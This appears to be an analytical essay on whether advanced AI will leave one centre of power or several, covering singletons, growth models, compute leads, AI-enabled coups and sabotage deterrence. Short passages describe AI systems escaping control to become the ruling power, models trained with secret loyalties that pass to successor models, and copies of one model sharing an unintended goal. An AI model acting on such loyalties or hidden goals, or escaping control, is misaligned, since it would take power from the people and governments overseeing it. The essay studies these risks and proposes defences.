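# Whether the Future Will Have One Centre of Power or Several, and How Much That Leaves at Stake in AI

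## What it means for the future to have one or several centres of power

Writers on the long-run effects of artificial intelligence disagree about how many powers will remain once machines do most of the world's work. Some expect a single government, company, alliance or AI system to gain control over everyone else and then decide what becomes of the world, possibly for good. Others expect several powers to coexist, roughly as states do now, each deciding what happens in its own part. How much is at stake in AI depends partly on who is right. If one power controls everything, nearly the whole future depends on who or what that power is, whereas a disaster in one of several powers may ruin only that power's share of the future.

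Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Alignment is how far an AI system pursues the goals its makers or users intend; a misaligned system pursues something else, perhaps very competently. The AI transition is the period in which AI systems come to do most of the work and decision-making that confers power, such as research, running firms and commanding weapons. Different states or companies may go through it separately, with different systems and different results, so there can be several AI transitions. The stakes of an AI transition are the difference in expected long-run value between its going well and its going badly, where "expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

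A centre of power is an agent, or a coalition that acts as one, that no other can overrule or remove without unacceptable losses. A future is multipolar if, in the long run, it has two or more such centres in contact with each other.

### Singletons and great powers

A future with one centre of power is usually called a singleton, a name that comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005). In set theory, a singleton is a set with one member. Bostrom uses the word for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". By his definition, that agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

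The term "singleton" covers much more than world government. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart, or what Bostrom calls a transcending upload, a human mind that someone has copied into a computer and enhanced until it is superintelligent. It could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with goals of their own, as a liberal democracy does, and those agents could elect the people who run it. On Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, which are situations such as an arms race, where everyone would be better off if all could bind themselves to stop but no one can safely stop alone. A singleton could arise from a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* gives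 the example of a first superintelligence project that could disarm every other military without bloodshed.

Scholars of international relations use "polarity" to mean the number of great powers at a given time, with allies grouped around them. A unipolar world has one great power, a bipolar world two, and a multipolar world three or more, whereas a multipolar future, as defined above, needs only two centres of power. The count depends on what one measures. The United States has generally been regarded as the only superpower since the end of the Cold War, and China's growth has made it a contender, but PESA Agora's *The Emerging International Order* points out that the word "superpower" has no formal definition and people apply it by judgement. The Munich Security Conference describes a similar dispute over money. Because central banks still rely on the dollar as their main reserve currency,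 economists speak of a "unipolar currency world". Others hold that the world is already multipolar, and their opponents reply that they give too much weight to potential.

Polarity is useful for the questions these scholars ask, many of which concern war. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* reports that the academic literature finds more wars in multipolar periods, though these are more likely to be civil wars and small conflicts than wars between great powers. But a unipolar world in this sense may be far from a singleton. David Matolcsi (2026), in *pause at least after unipolarity*, argues that lasting military unipolarity is likely to arrive within the lifetime of people now living. When a reader objected that the United States already had its "unipolar moment" around 2000, Matolcsi answered that even then the United States could not easily have stopped China by force. China had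 nuclear weapons, and Russia might have intervened with its own giant arsenal. So the world's strongest state lacked the first of Bostrom's two powers, and its lead has shrunk in the quarter of a century since.

Counting centres of power gives a higher number than counting great powers. A middling state with nuclear weapons is not a great power, but it is a centre of power because no one can remove its government without unacceptable losses. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and most of them are far from being superpowers.

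### Hard cases

The definition is easy to apply to an emperor of the world. It gets harder with arrangements that people actually propose or predict.

A world federation can be a singleton even if its members keep their own laws, languages and elected governments, as long as none of them could successfully leave or fight it. A federation with the only army and the right to tax has both of Bostrom's powers, but one whose members keep their armies and may secede has neither. Bostrom names the League of Nations and the United Nations as the most ambitious attempts so far at limited world government, but the United Nations has neither power. Even a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach of it.

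Convergence is a stranger case, in which all sufficiently advanced societies come to accept the same values with no government above them. Bostrom counts the values, together with everyone who holds them, as an "agency" in his broad sense, and so as a singleton. That seems right for only some kinds of shared value. Two societies that both want the universe to contain as much happiness as possible have nothing to fight over, though they might still arm if neither could find out what the other really wanted. If each society instead wants its own members to rule, they also share a value, in a sense, but it sets them against each other. If the ability to solve coordination problems makes something a singleton, then convergence produces one only where the shared values concern the world at large and each society can check that the others hold them.

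A moral code could have a similar effect through incentives. Bostrom imagines a code that requires its followers to give preferential treatment to one another. Once enough people follow it, outsiders gain by joining. Let *b* be what a person would gain if everyone favoured them, *p* the fraction of the population that already follows the code, and *c* what a person gives up by obeying it. An outsider does better to join when *pb* > *c*, that is, once *p* exceeds *c*/*b*. To take invented numbers, if obeying the code means giving up 1 and universal adoption would bring each person 4, the code will spread unaided once more than a quarter of the population has adopted it. This works only if followers can tell who else obeys. Otherwise outsiders receive the favours without obeying, and the code stops spreading. To create a singleton, even a universally adopted code must be prescriptive enough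 to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across the whole society. If everyone obeyed a ban on theft, they could still have an arms race. A code that also limited everyone's weapons and committed a fixed part of everyone's resources to common projects would come much closer to a singleton.

Matolcsi describes a treaty between major powers, such as the United States and China, that AI would enforce. The powers would agree not to build superintelligence or other terrible weapons and not to invade one another, and they would give AI systems enough military force to hold them to it. He argues that the treaty would be stable only if no side could withdraw on its own and switch off the surveillance on its territory. The parties might still end it by mutual agreement.

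The enforcer has one of Bostrom's two powers, the ability to put down any threat to itself, but little of the other, control over its domain. It freezes the borders, which is some control over territory, but leaves taxes, laws and nearly everything else to the governments. Matolcsi hopes that countries would keep their sovereignty outside military matters and the building of stronger AI, and so would not quite call the result a world government. Bostrom would probably call it a singleton anyway, since he allows for a machine that enforces a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise goes unnoticed. Whatever it is called, governments with different values would still choose what to do with their own resources. The treaty would be an ordinary bargain between two centres of power if either side could leave it.

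Suppose that two hostile states keep separate governments and armies but run both on copies of one AI model. Whether they remain two powers depends on alignment. If each copy does what its own government wants, they do, and sharing a model matters about as much as two armies buying the same rifle. But if the model has acquired a goal that nobody intended, the copies in both states probably have it. If that goal concerns the world at large, the copies have reason to act together, and the two powers may have converged into one. If each copy's goal is only to preserve itself, the copies may be rivals.

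Bostrom accepts that many singletons could coexist in the universe if they were civilisations too far apart ever to affect one another, since each would be supreme over everything it could reach. The universe would then contain many powers but would not be multipolar in the sense used here, because they could not fight, trade with or rescue one another.

| Case | Agents | Value systems | Centres of power |
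|---|---|---|---|
| World federation with the only army | Billions | Many | One |
| Federation whose members can secede and fight | Billions | Many | Several |
| Societies with the same values about the world at large | Many | One | One, if each can verify the others' values |
| Universal moral code | Billions | Many, within the code | One if the code is detailed, several if it is thin |
| Rivals under an AI-enforced treaty that none can leave | Many | Two or more | One over the use of force; the governments keep the rest |
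| Two states running copies of one AI model | Many copies | Two if each copy obeys its state, one if all have the same unintended goal | Two or one |
| Civilisations out of contact | Any number | Any number | One or more in each region |

How much is at stake depends at least as much on the number of value systems as on the number of powers. A federation with a single army could still accommodate many value systems by giving each of a thousand communities a share of its resources to use as it liked. Several powers that all depend on the same misaligned model, on the other hand, might remain separate states but devote all their resources to the same worthless end.

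### Three time scales

Someone who predicts a multipolar future may mean that several powers will build and use AI during the AI transition, that there will be several powers on Earth afterwards, or that several powers will hold different regions of space over millions of years. Evidence about one of these periods can be nearly useless for predicting another.

Most of the evidence cited today concerns the transition. The investor Balaji Srinivasan, in *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*, observes that many models from many factions have reached similar capabilities and that the best has no huge lead. He thinks AI has so far spread power out, given the number of AI companies, the high-quality open-source models on the way and how much a small team can now do. *All Watched Over* (2026) describes the opposite trend. Computers have become smaller and more widely distributed since the 1970s,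 but AI systems gain intelligence through ever more computing power, data and electricity, and have been moving into ever larger data centres. The essay adds that the United States is falling behind on models whose files anyone can download and run, while closed models face growing restrictions. These observations are compatible, because a handful of companies can stay level with one another while the price of joining them rises beyond what anyone else can afford. In that case there would be several powers, but only a few.

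Forecasts of the transition have tended to predict one centre of power, contrary to Srinivasan. According to *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, most scenarios in which something close to AGI arrives within two to five years end with one power, either because AI companies work closely with a government or come under its ownership, or because an AI escapes control. The post suggests considering decentralised scenarios as well, but does not predict that one will happen.

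A balance of power during the transition could still collapse later. According to Matolcsi, permanent multipolarity on Earth would involve hostile great powers pointing missiles at each other while they develop better and better AI. Either no side would ever get far enough ahead to disarm the rest, or every side that did would decline to do so. He thinks this is possible but unlikely, and expects a war or a treaty to end the standoff. Bostrom thinks it "more likely true than not" that intelligent life from Earth will *eventually* form a singleton. Both predictions are about the long run, so a dozen evenly matched AI companies in the 2020s would be weak evidence against either.

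Over millions of years, the largest question is who holds the stars. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) estimate that roughly 10²² star systems are within reach. They think a group holding a star system could plausibly defend it even against a much better-resourced attacker, because the distances between systems are so great. If that is right, the first division of space might last indefinitely. This would be a case of lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before.

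Space could end up with more or fewer powers than Earth. A singleton on Earth might divide the stars among its communities by agreement, or send out colonies and lose control of them. If several powers survived on Earth but only one could launch ships, that one could end up with almost everything. If value is linear, meaning that it grows in proportion to the resources devoted to it, Earth is a tiny part of what is at stake, and the balance of power on it matters mainly because it affects who settles the rest.

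### The argument for lower stakes

The reasoning from several powers to lower stakes has four premises.

1. Several centres of power will persist.
2. So one AI transition settles only part of the future.
3. Humans, or AIs acting for them, stay among the powers.
4. A future partly held by other values is not a near-total loss.

Therefore less depends on one transition than if the winner took everything.

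Srinivasan comes close to asserting both the first and third premises. "There is no AGI, there are many AGIs", he writes, and so "we should expect a balance of power between various human/AI fusions". He contrasts this with a single dominant AGI "that will turn us all into paperclips", a standard image of misaligned AI converting the world into something pointless. The word "fusions" implies the third premise because it puts people inside each competing power. His grounds for that premise are weaker than those for the first. He argues that AI amplifies its user and still needs a person to set goals, write prompts and check results, but he grants that these limits may not last. If they don't, many AIs could remain in balance with no humans among them.

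MacAskill and Assadi give the most careful defence of the second and fourth premises. They argue against Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that anyone acting for the good of all should maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a drastic and permanent loss of humanity's potential. They think the rule makes most sense if almost all possible futures are either nearly worthless or extremely good. But dividing resources between groups can produce futures of intermediate value. Suppose a hypothetical good, "valorium", yields more moral value per unit of resources than anything else. Even if almost every other use of resources is negligible by comparison, a future in which some groups produce valorium and others do not could have any value from about zero to the maximum, depending on how much of the cosmos each group controls. The fourth premise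 therefore does not require optimism about other people's values. It can be true because those values produce something worthwhile, or just because the part of the cosmos those people do not control keeps its worth.

MacAskill and Assadi do not conclude that less is at stake, and someone who accepts everything they say about divided resources may still regard the AI transition as enormously important. They treat the arrival of AGI as one of the main moments when power and values could become permanent. Because the shares of resources may last, they think it is important to influence who gets them. They suggest, among other things, spreading power among the institutions that will govern AGI, so that no single country or company dominates.

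Although Bostrom expects a singleton to form, he warns that "If a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". Where there are several states, a ruinous one may fall behind its competitors, lose its people to emigration, suffer invasion, or learn from neighbours that do better. Dividing resources among several powers limits how much one failure can destroy, but competition and example may also repair the failure. This repair depends on contact, so civilisations out of reach of one another would get none of it, and powers that could perfectly seal and defend their territory might get very little.

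An example with invented numbers illustrates the argument. Suppose the reachable universe is worth 100 if good values govern all of it, value is linear in the share they govern, and misaligned AI produces nothing of value. If one power is going to take everything, its transition is worth 100 if it goes well and 0 if it goes badly, so the stakes are 100. If four powers will hold equal shares, and each transition settles only its own share, the stakes of any one transition are 25. The value the other three powers produce doesn't affect that figure, because it is the same whether this transition goes well or badly. If the failed power's share passes to a rival whose values yield 60 per cent as much, that share is still worth 15, and the stakes fall to 10.

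Links between the powers raise the figure again. If all four run copies of the same model, they may succeed or fail together, and the choice of that model has stakes of 100. The stakes are also 100 if a misaligned AI in one state can destroy the other three.

The comparison also assumes that we know who wins. Before that is known, four equally matched contenders in a winner-takes-all race each have a one in four chance of deciding the fate of 100. Each therefore has an expected stake of 25, the same as if the future were divided equally among them. For these contenders, dividing the future changes how risk is spread but does not lower the expected stakes. It lowers the expected stakes for a power whose chance of winning everything would have been greater than its share of a divided future, such as a clear leader in the race.

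Finally, the stakes can be low even when the prospects are bad. Suppose the third premise is false and competition will push humans out whatever happens, leaving only powers that produce nothing of value. A transition that goes well then secures its 25 only for a while. The long-run stakes are close to 0 because the future is worth close to 0 whether or not the transition goes well.

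## Whether AI will let one power overtake the rest

Several centres of power can last only if none of them gets far enough ahead to overpower the others. Such a lead is called a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines as enough of an advantage to achieve "complete world domination". A state that could disarm all the others but prefers to leave them alone still has this advantage, and the others stay independent only as long as that preference lasts.

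Being far richer than everyone else may not be enough to dominate them. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that its nuclear weapons and the artillery it could fire at Seoul give it much more than a twentieth of the influence. A coalition with 5 per cent of world output might similarly be able to resist one with 95 per cent. But if a single nuclear power learned to stop nuclear missiles, it might conquer the world without first becoming much richer than its rivals.

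Bostrom judged whether AI will produce such a lead by comparing the front-runner's head start over its nearest rival with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts a few weeks and the nearest rival is six months behind, the leader finishes before the rival begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it side by side. For a takeoff of months or a few years, Bostrom thought either could happen.

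A lead could come from AI that speeds up AI research, from faster industrial growth, from an early claim on resources in space, or from a small group seizing control of a state that is already powerful.

### One project or the whole economy

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about AI takeoff on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff, in which one project, perhaps quite a small one, would build an AI able to improve its own design, and each improvement would make the AI better at finding the next. He based this partly on human evolution. Human brains are only three or four times as large as those of chimpanzees and share most of their structure, yet humans build cities and rockets. If blind natural selection produced such a large gain in ability through a modest change, an AI that could deliberately redesign itself might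 gain far more, and too quickly for anyone else to copy it.

Hanson agreed that growth might speed up until the world economy doubled in months or even weeks, but he disagreed about who would share in that growth. He argued that useful innovations are mostly small and come from many places. A capable AI would need a vast stock of knowledge, much of which its makers would have to get from others, and firms that traded with one another would outpace a firm that tried to do everything alone. He also noted that farming and industry each raised the growth rate many times over without their inventors ending up owning the world.

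Hanson and Yudkowsky could agree about the speed of progress and still disagree about how many powers it would leave, because their main disagreement is about how much of an improvement stays with the project that made it. Events since 2008 support parts of both positions. Today's models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, cost far more than a small team could afford, and use methods that spread between laboratories within months, all of which supports Hanson's position. But one general method now produces systems that write software, translate and prove theorems, which looks more like Yudkowsky's general intelligence than like a collection of specialised parts from many suppliers. Neither observation settles the dispute, because it was about AI that does most of the research itself.

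### The arithmetic of a widening lead

Let *x* be the size of an economy and *x*′ the rate at which it increases. If growth is proportional to size, then *x*′ = *gx* for some constant *g*, and the economy grows exponentially. If two countries have the same *g*, the ratio between the sizes of their economies stays constant, so a country eight times as large as its neighbour is still eight times as large a century later, although both are much richer.

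Assadi notes that a power could fall behind by stagnating while a rival grows at a normal pace. At 3 per cent a year, the rival would grow about 19-fold in a century, which is slow enough for the stagnating power to notice and respond.

AI might change the equation itself. If machines can do all the work, including building more machines, then extra output buys extra labour, which produces still more output. Growth may then accelerate as the economy gets bigger. A simple equation with this property is *x*′ = *x*², in which a country twice as large has twice the percentage growth rate. A country that starts at size *x*₀ reaches size *x*₀/(1 − *x*₀*t*) at time *t*. The table shows two countries that start at 1.1 and 1.0, using invented numbers and an arbitrary unit of time.

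| Time | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

Both economies double before the ratio between them changes much, and most of the divergence comes at the end. (The equation makes the larger economy infinite shortly after time 0.9, so it must stop holding before then.) The time lag between them stays constant, with the smaller economy reaching any given size about 0.09 units after the larger one. The gap in size becomes huge because, by the end, so much growth takes place within that interval.

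If *x*′ = *x*ᵖ for both countries, the ratio between them grows whenever *p* is greater than 1, not just when it is 2. The ratio stays fixed when *p* equals 1 and falls towards 1 when *p* is less than 1.

The result also depends on growth continuing. Suppose that growth stops for everyone at a size of 110, because there is nothing useful left to invent and no more land or energy to exploit. The larger country reaches that size at time 0.9 and the smaller at 0.99. If one unit of time is ten years, the leader has about eleven months to make its lead permanent before the smaller country catches up.

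Copying also narrows the gap, but only if it is fast. Suppose the smaller country acquires everything the leader has after a delay of 0.05. At time 0.9 it is then at about 17 rather than 10, which cuts the ratio from 11 to 6.5. With a delay of 0.01, the ratio falls to about 2. A delay that hardly mattered when growth was slow can leave the copier far behind when growth is fast, so copying has to speed up as growth does.

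If several countries exchange goods and ideas freely, each one's growth depends on their combined size rather than its own, and the largest has no special advantage over its partners.

### Whether one country could outgrow the others

Tom Davidson applies this reasoning to real economies in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth, without military action. He assumes that AI and robots take over mental and physical labour and that growth then keeps accelerating until output doubles every couple of years or faster. He thinks doubling times of weeks are plausible near the limits of technology. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

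The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to grow on its own, the other countries could form a trading bloc three times its size and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the leader in AI might reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. A 25 per cent share cannot itself rise eightfold, but the estimate makes sense if American output rises eightfold relative to everyone else's, from a ratio of 1:3 to 8:3, which is a share of 73 per cent.

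Assadi estimates that Britain rose from about 1 per cent to 15 per cent, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 per cent to about 95. But the same growth relative to the rest would take it only to about 76 per cent. Britain is also a weak precedent for lasting dominance, because Germany, the United States and others industrialised later and overtook it. Assadi acknowledges that several countries might accelerate at nearly the same time, leaving the balance of power much as it was.

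No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on a supply chain that runs through many countries, and without trade the United States would have to work out for itself how to build the chip-printing machines made by the Dutch company ASML. Davidson replies that a country with more than half of world output could withstand the loss of trade. If an abrupt end to trade cut every country's output to a third, the leader would still produce more than half of the total, and it would soon recover if economies were doubling every year or every week. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get terms that preserve its lead.

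He finds it much harder to answer the objection that rivals can copy the leader's technology. Imitating a technology is faster than discovering it, which is one reason Japan and China grew so fast in the twentieth century. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance improved with computing power, made similar systems easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek then built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Rivals can also buy access to a model and train their own on its answers, or buy a robot and take it apart to learn how it works.

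Commerce would spread the technology even without spies. The United States might have the best AI, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are elsewhere. Davidson imagines American AI systems teaching German workers to build new kinds of robots with German machines. Those robots, and the robots they went on to build, would be in Germany. If American AI companies compete for such customers, the Germans may even keep most of the profit. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid its companies to make very lucrative sales, which would make Americans poorer in the short run in order to hold foreigners back even more.

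Diffusion could slow down, though. Much of what leaks from an industry gets out through people who change jobs, talk to friends or take bribes. If AI systems do the research inside a few closely guarded data centres, far fewer people will have valuable knowledge to pass on.

A bloc that tried to outgrow everyone else would also set a precedent that could be used against its own members. If a hundred people had equal shares of the economy, fifty-one of them could trade only with each other and leave the other forty-nine behind, but then twenty-six of the fifty-one could do the same to their partners, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson doubts that this fear would stop a bloc with a common ideology, or a single country whose government can prevent its regions from breaking away.

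He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading, and he is unsure whether any country would make that effort. He thinks the most likely way this would happen is that the United States and its allies, which together already produce more than half of world output, would extend today's controls on chip exports to leave authoritarian states behind. If the allies kept their own governments, armies and AI systems after such a victory, there would still be several centres of power, though fewer than before.

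### Claims in space and a company on its own

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a modest head start in collecting the rest from space might matter more than a large lead on the ground. Davidson leaves open whether the contest would be winner-takes-all. A country with 60 per cent of world output might get 60 per cent of the solar system, particularly if its rivals anticipated the race, or it might get there first and take more than 90 per cent.

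Even dividing space resources in proportion to economic output could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country reaches 90 per cent of world output while its technology is far ahead. Once it runs out of things to invent, the others catch up and its share falls. But if it claims 90 per cent of the solar system before then, the others will still have only a tenth of the resources after they match its technology. This assumes the country can hold what it has claimed, which depends on the balance between attack and defence in space.

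These schemes depend on machines that nobody has built. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from the AI research institute Epoch AI, JS Denain and Anson Ho complain that predictions of Dyson swarms (fleets of solar collectors around the sun) often rest only on AI becoming more capable, without serious study of how hard the swarms would be to build. If building them takes many decades, rivals will have that long to catch up before anyone can claim the sun's output.

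Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its own research before anyone else and buying up most of the world's AI chips. It would then need more factories, machines and other physical capital than everyone else combined. The world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. Davidson estimates that just after AGI, the company could double its capital about once a year. Starting from $1 trillion, it would need more than eight years to pass the world's current total, and it would have to keep its monopoly and hold off its own government throughout. If it could double its capital every month instead, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson calls the outcome unlikely but "strikingly plausible". He later judged it more likely, because the company might by then have AI well beyond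 AGI and build machines much faster.

### Seizing a state from within

A company or faction might find it easier to take over a powerful state than to outgrow one. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Until now, anyone who wanted to seize or keep power illegally has needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, and the attempt could fail if enough of them refused. If AI systems can replace these people, that obstacle disappears.

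"AI-Enabled Coups" describes several ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could deploy military and administrative AI that is loyal to him personally instead of to the law. People who build AI systems could train secret loyalties into them, which would pass to later models if the earlier ones helped train them. A small group could also have sole access to the strongest systems, giving it better strategy, weapons design and hacking than the rest of the government has. To prevent this, the paper proposes AI that refuses to help with coups, independent audits for hidden loyalties, and shared access to powerful systems.

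A coup changes who controls a centre of power without changing how many there are, but it could affect that number through what the new rulers do next. Davidson doubts that the United States would try to outgrow everyone else, since its companies want foreign customers and many of its citizens would object to impoverishing other democracies. A small group with obedient AI in every ministry could ignore both pressures. A coup would also leave fewer independent parties inside the country for moral trade, meaning exchanges that leave each party's moral view better satisfied.

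### Rivals who act before the gap opens

All the growth models assume that the losing side does nothing to prevent its defeat. But a nuclear state that expected to be powerless within two years could start a war, and people who study war have long regarded such fears as one of its causes. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that the idea goes back to Thucydides. They worry that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a defence that stops every missile, and so leave a rival unable to retaliate.

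Rendall and colleagues cite some who doubt this will happen. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such attempts even if a superintelligence made them, and others expect spies to erase any advantage quickly. But a government that believes it is about to lose its deterrent may strike early in a crisis, even if it is wrong.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using this danger to create stability, through what it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state is close to superintelligence, its rivals expect that it will either dominate them or lose control of the system, with disastrous results for everybody. Either prospect gives them a reason to sabotage the project. They could begin with spies and covert cyberattacks on the model's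 training, then attack power supplies, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. Because each state knows this, it has little to gain from racing to superintelligence. The paper recommends that governments make the threat explicit, agree on the steps of escalation, and build data centres away from cities so that an attack need not kill many people.

For mutual sabotage to work, a state has to see the danger in time and be able to remove it. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt both in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). A missile test is visible from space, but an improvement in a training method may leave no trace outside the lab. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI in general cannot be counted like planes or missiles, and that the available measurements of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments may therefore reach quite different conclusions about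 who is ahead.

Sabotage may also only delay a rival's project. An attacker can destroy chips, but the people who worked on the model still know how to build it and have backups, and the victim can spread its next project over several hidden or hardened sites. The incentives also differ from those of nuclear deterrence. A state with submarines full of missiles can wait because it will be able to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds. This gives it a reason to act too soon if it is unsure how close the rival is.

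These objections weaken the case for a stable balance, but they do not show that one power will overtake the rest. A threat that fails half the time might still deter a government that fears nuclear war. If it fails to deter, there could be a war in which both sides lose their lead, or the leader could reach superintelligence a year later than planned, still ahead of its rivals. Rendall and colleagues add that a race could end with no human winner, because an AI that escaped control might become the ruling power.

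### Leads and lags among present models

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model has changed 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and a typical model has stayed on top for about seven weeks. These leads are measured for single models, so a company that replaced its own top model could have led for longer.

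The gaps between the leading models are also small. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol 162. By Epoch AI's count, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 amounts to about seven weeks of progress. On tests of software engineering, the skill most obviously useful for speeding up AI research, Anthropic's model was ahead by three points.

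The gap between countries is wider. Every model to reach the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, within a range of four to fourteen.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the quickest way for capabilities to spread. Epoch AI found that the best of them lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three in an earlier study covering 2023 to October 2025. The four-month figure uses a lenient test, which counts an open model as having caught up once the older closed model is no longer better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, or about seven months at the recent rate of progress. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model released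 in April 2026, scored about 152, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same week, scored about 159.

The true lag is probably longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their makers tune them more aggressively to public tests, and companies with closed models do not always release their best systems. Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026 for hacking and other cyber skills, which matter more to a struggle for power than most things the general index measures.

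Evidence on chips points towards fewer contenders. Nvidia designs most of the processors used for advanced AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the leading ones, and ASML alone makes the machines that print their finest features. A government that controls one of these companies can stop a rival from competing, or at least slow it down. But no country controls the whole supply chain, so it is hard for any of them to make advanced chips alone. Some chips also get past export controls. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports, a pattern consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips.

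A lead in computing power can also appear quickly. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales had always grown at that rate, the most recent year's chips would make up 60 per cent of all the AI computing power ever sold. A company or government that started with very little and bought more than five-sixths of that year's chips would then have more computing power than everyone else combined. It would lose that lead within a year if it bought none of the next year's chips.

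### Whether AI research is feeding on itself

Today's leads in AI are short, but people still do much of the research. How long those leads stay harmless depends on whether AI research enters accelerating growth, where each advance makes further progress faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when that would happen. It centres on algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers find ways to reach the same ability with less computing power. For instance, the computing time needed to match GPT-2's performance on its basic training task fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026.

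Efficiency affects its own growth in two ways. Past discoveries make new ones easier or, more often, harder, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Past discoveries also produce more capable AI, which helps with research. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. Writing *A* for efficiency, *A*′ for its rate of improvement and *C* for AI capability, the total effect of *A* on *A*′ is

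ε(*A*′, *A*) + ε(*A*′, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*)

where ε(*A*′, *C*), for example, is the elasticity of *A*′ with respect to *C*. The first term is the effect of past discoveries on the difficulty of new ones, and the product is the loop through better AI. If the total is greater than 1, progress accelerates with no further growth in researchers or computing power. If it is less than 1, progress slows unless people keep adding more of both. This total has the same role as the exponent *p* in the growth example, where rivals drift apart only when *p* exceeds 1.

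By a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues find that AI research would become self-sustaining in this sense if each additional point on Epoch's index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. AI companies' reports of their engineers' productivity gains imply an increase of about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. So the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but it has been getting stronger.

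Both numbers are rough. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. Acceleration could also stall for lack of data, computing power for experiments, or people to do the parts of the research AI still does badly. Or AI might become very good at improving AI but much less good at anything that matters to the wider economy. The two authors do not find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming and say they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

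There might be little warning. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI self-improvement with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to enough further improvement to more than offset the growing difficulty of research. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress speed up, just as an epidemic can be growing while cases are still few. Fast progress also doesn't prove that the number has passed 1, since larger budgets could produce the same speed for a while.

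### What a lead of a few months is worth

The same lead in time can give very different advantages in power. If a rival trails by four months and the source of the leader's power doubles every year, the leader is 26 per cent ahead. If it doubles every month, the leader is 16 times ahead, and if it doubles every two weeks, about 400 times. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a steady lag of a few months, or even a slowly shrinking one, is poor evidence that the leader will never dominate. Epoch's measurements come from years in which four months made a difference of about five points on its index.

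The leading company or government might also lengthen the lag on purpose by no longer releasing its best models, since rivals learn a great deal from products on sale. It would then be hard to tell from public scores how far ahead it was.

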